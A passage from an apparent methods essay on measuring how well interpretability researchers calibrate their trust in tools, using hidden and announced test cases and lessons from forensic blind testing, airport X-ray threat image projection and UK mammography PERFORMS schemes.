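Employees may also find it hard to refuse to take part. All the fingerprint examiners gave written consent, but Ulery and colleagues report that employers had encouraged or required some of them to participate. A laboratory could let someone outside management hold the individual results. It could also promise not to use them in appraisals, and their large standard errors are another good reason not to use them that way.

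At the end of the year, each researcher, including those who had no feedback until then, should see their own results, the genuine outputs and the answers. Staal and colleagues also gave every intern the explanations after the test. Until this debriefing, some people will hold false beliefs about the models in the swapped cases, so those models should have code names and not be used in the laboratory's real work.

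### People who know they are being tested

Researchers may read a tool's output more carefully in a test than in their ordinary work. Forensic laboratories have the same problem with announced tests. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that these tests may inflate accuracy, and notes complaints that they are too easy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on hidden samples than on announced ones.

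Hundl and colleagues' laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center, responded by hiding test cases among the real ones, with a target of 5% of casework. Between 2015 and 2018, it submitted 973 hidden cases, and analysts completed 901 and recognised 51. One clue was handwriting too neat for a police officer. One examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Analysts receive a gift card for spotting a test case and pay a dollar for wrongly flagging a real one. The laboratory uses their reasons for suspicion to make later test cases more realistic.

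An interpretability team could hide one sealed case among every 20 or so readings and compare the results with those from the announced sessions. It would have to keep these cases from influencing real safety decisions. The Houston laboratory handled a similar risk by keeping its invented fingerprint records in a local database and out of the state and national ones.

The Houston laboratory counted all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, including one in which the analyst had recovered only part of the text messages on a phone. A test that nobody can fail gives no information about calibration. The interpretability laboratory should therefore write its marking rules before the first session and include cases hard enough for good researchers to get wrong.

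Hidden cases may change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and feedback, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggest that the extra targets worked by making Ts seem more common, and that they helped little with targets of a different kind.

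A researcher who regularly meets planted deception may therefore get better at noticing deception in real models, but not at noticing other problems. That improvement would be welcome, but it would make tested researchers less typical of untested ones. A large laboratory, or several together, could test some people only at the beginning and end of the year. If those people end the year more overconfident than the people who took all four tests, the testing itself has probably reduced overconfidence.

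### Whether test cases resemble real ones

Airports have long used artificial cases. Because real weapons are rare, many airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' luggage. Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners found 88% of the projected threats, and asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images.

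The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged this of 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with bags. If screeners learn to look for the flaws, the 88% overstates how well they would find a real weapon. Interpretability researchers could also learn to recognise the traces of artificial training. The laboratory should ask them to flag cases that look planted and score those separately.

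Breast screening offers some evidence that an artificial test can measure a real skill. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme in which they assess 60 test cases twice a year, many of them difficult cancers. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen and James, 2020) compared readers' test results with their everyday work. Readers with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and the others found 7.9. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the test can identify people who need help.

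In 2021, PERFORMS also offered an extra set of cases to teach readers which harmless features they could ignore. Chen, James and colleagues, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, report that 317 readers took the regular test before and after the extra set. The share of cases they recalled fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share of normal cases they cleared rose from 83.3% to 88.0%. They may have learned to recognise harmless features or just become more reluctant to recall anyone. The abstract doesn't give the cancer detection rate, which would help to distinguish these explanations, or any results for readers who skipped the extra set.

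Chen and James could validate the test because screening programmes record how many cancers each reader finds. Interpretability researchers have no comparable record. They could start one by writing down, as a probability, how likely each important reading in their real work is to be correct, and scoring it if they later learn the answer, for example from the training data. The readings they can score won't be a random sample, so this record could supplement the sealed cases but not replace them.

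### Tools that change and time that is short

A tool may change several times during a year-long study, so a rise in accuracy could mean that the researchers improved or that the tool did. To separate the two, the laboratory can save the tool's output for all cases at the start and use it in every session. By month twelve, however, researchers may be out of practice with the old version, so each session should also include a few cases with output from the current version.

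When a new version of the tool comes out, the laboratory can also measure how trust carries over from the old one by testing researchers before they have seen any of the new version's mistakes. If they are 85% confident from the first case, that confidence must come from the old version, from colleagues or from the developers' promises. Giving the same cases to newly hired researchers can show whether months with the tool have made their colleagues more accurate or only more confident.

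At five minutes per case, a session lasts seven and a half hours. Four sessions with 20 people take 600 hours, roughly a third of one person's working year, not counting the time to prepare cases. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. Five minutes is far too short for a researcher to annotate an attribution graph, so a test of graphs would have to use already annotated graphs or far fewer cases.

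A smaller laboratory could follow PERFORMS and run 60 cases twice a year. It should drop the feedback comparison first, because that needs the most people. It should keep the blanks and the cases without the tool, because otherwise a high score could come from a habit of saying yes or from the transcript alone. The first session matters most, because the laboratory cannot later measure how far researchers trusted a tool before they had used it.
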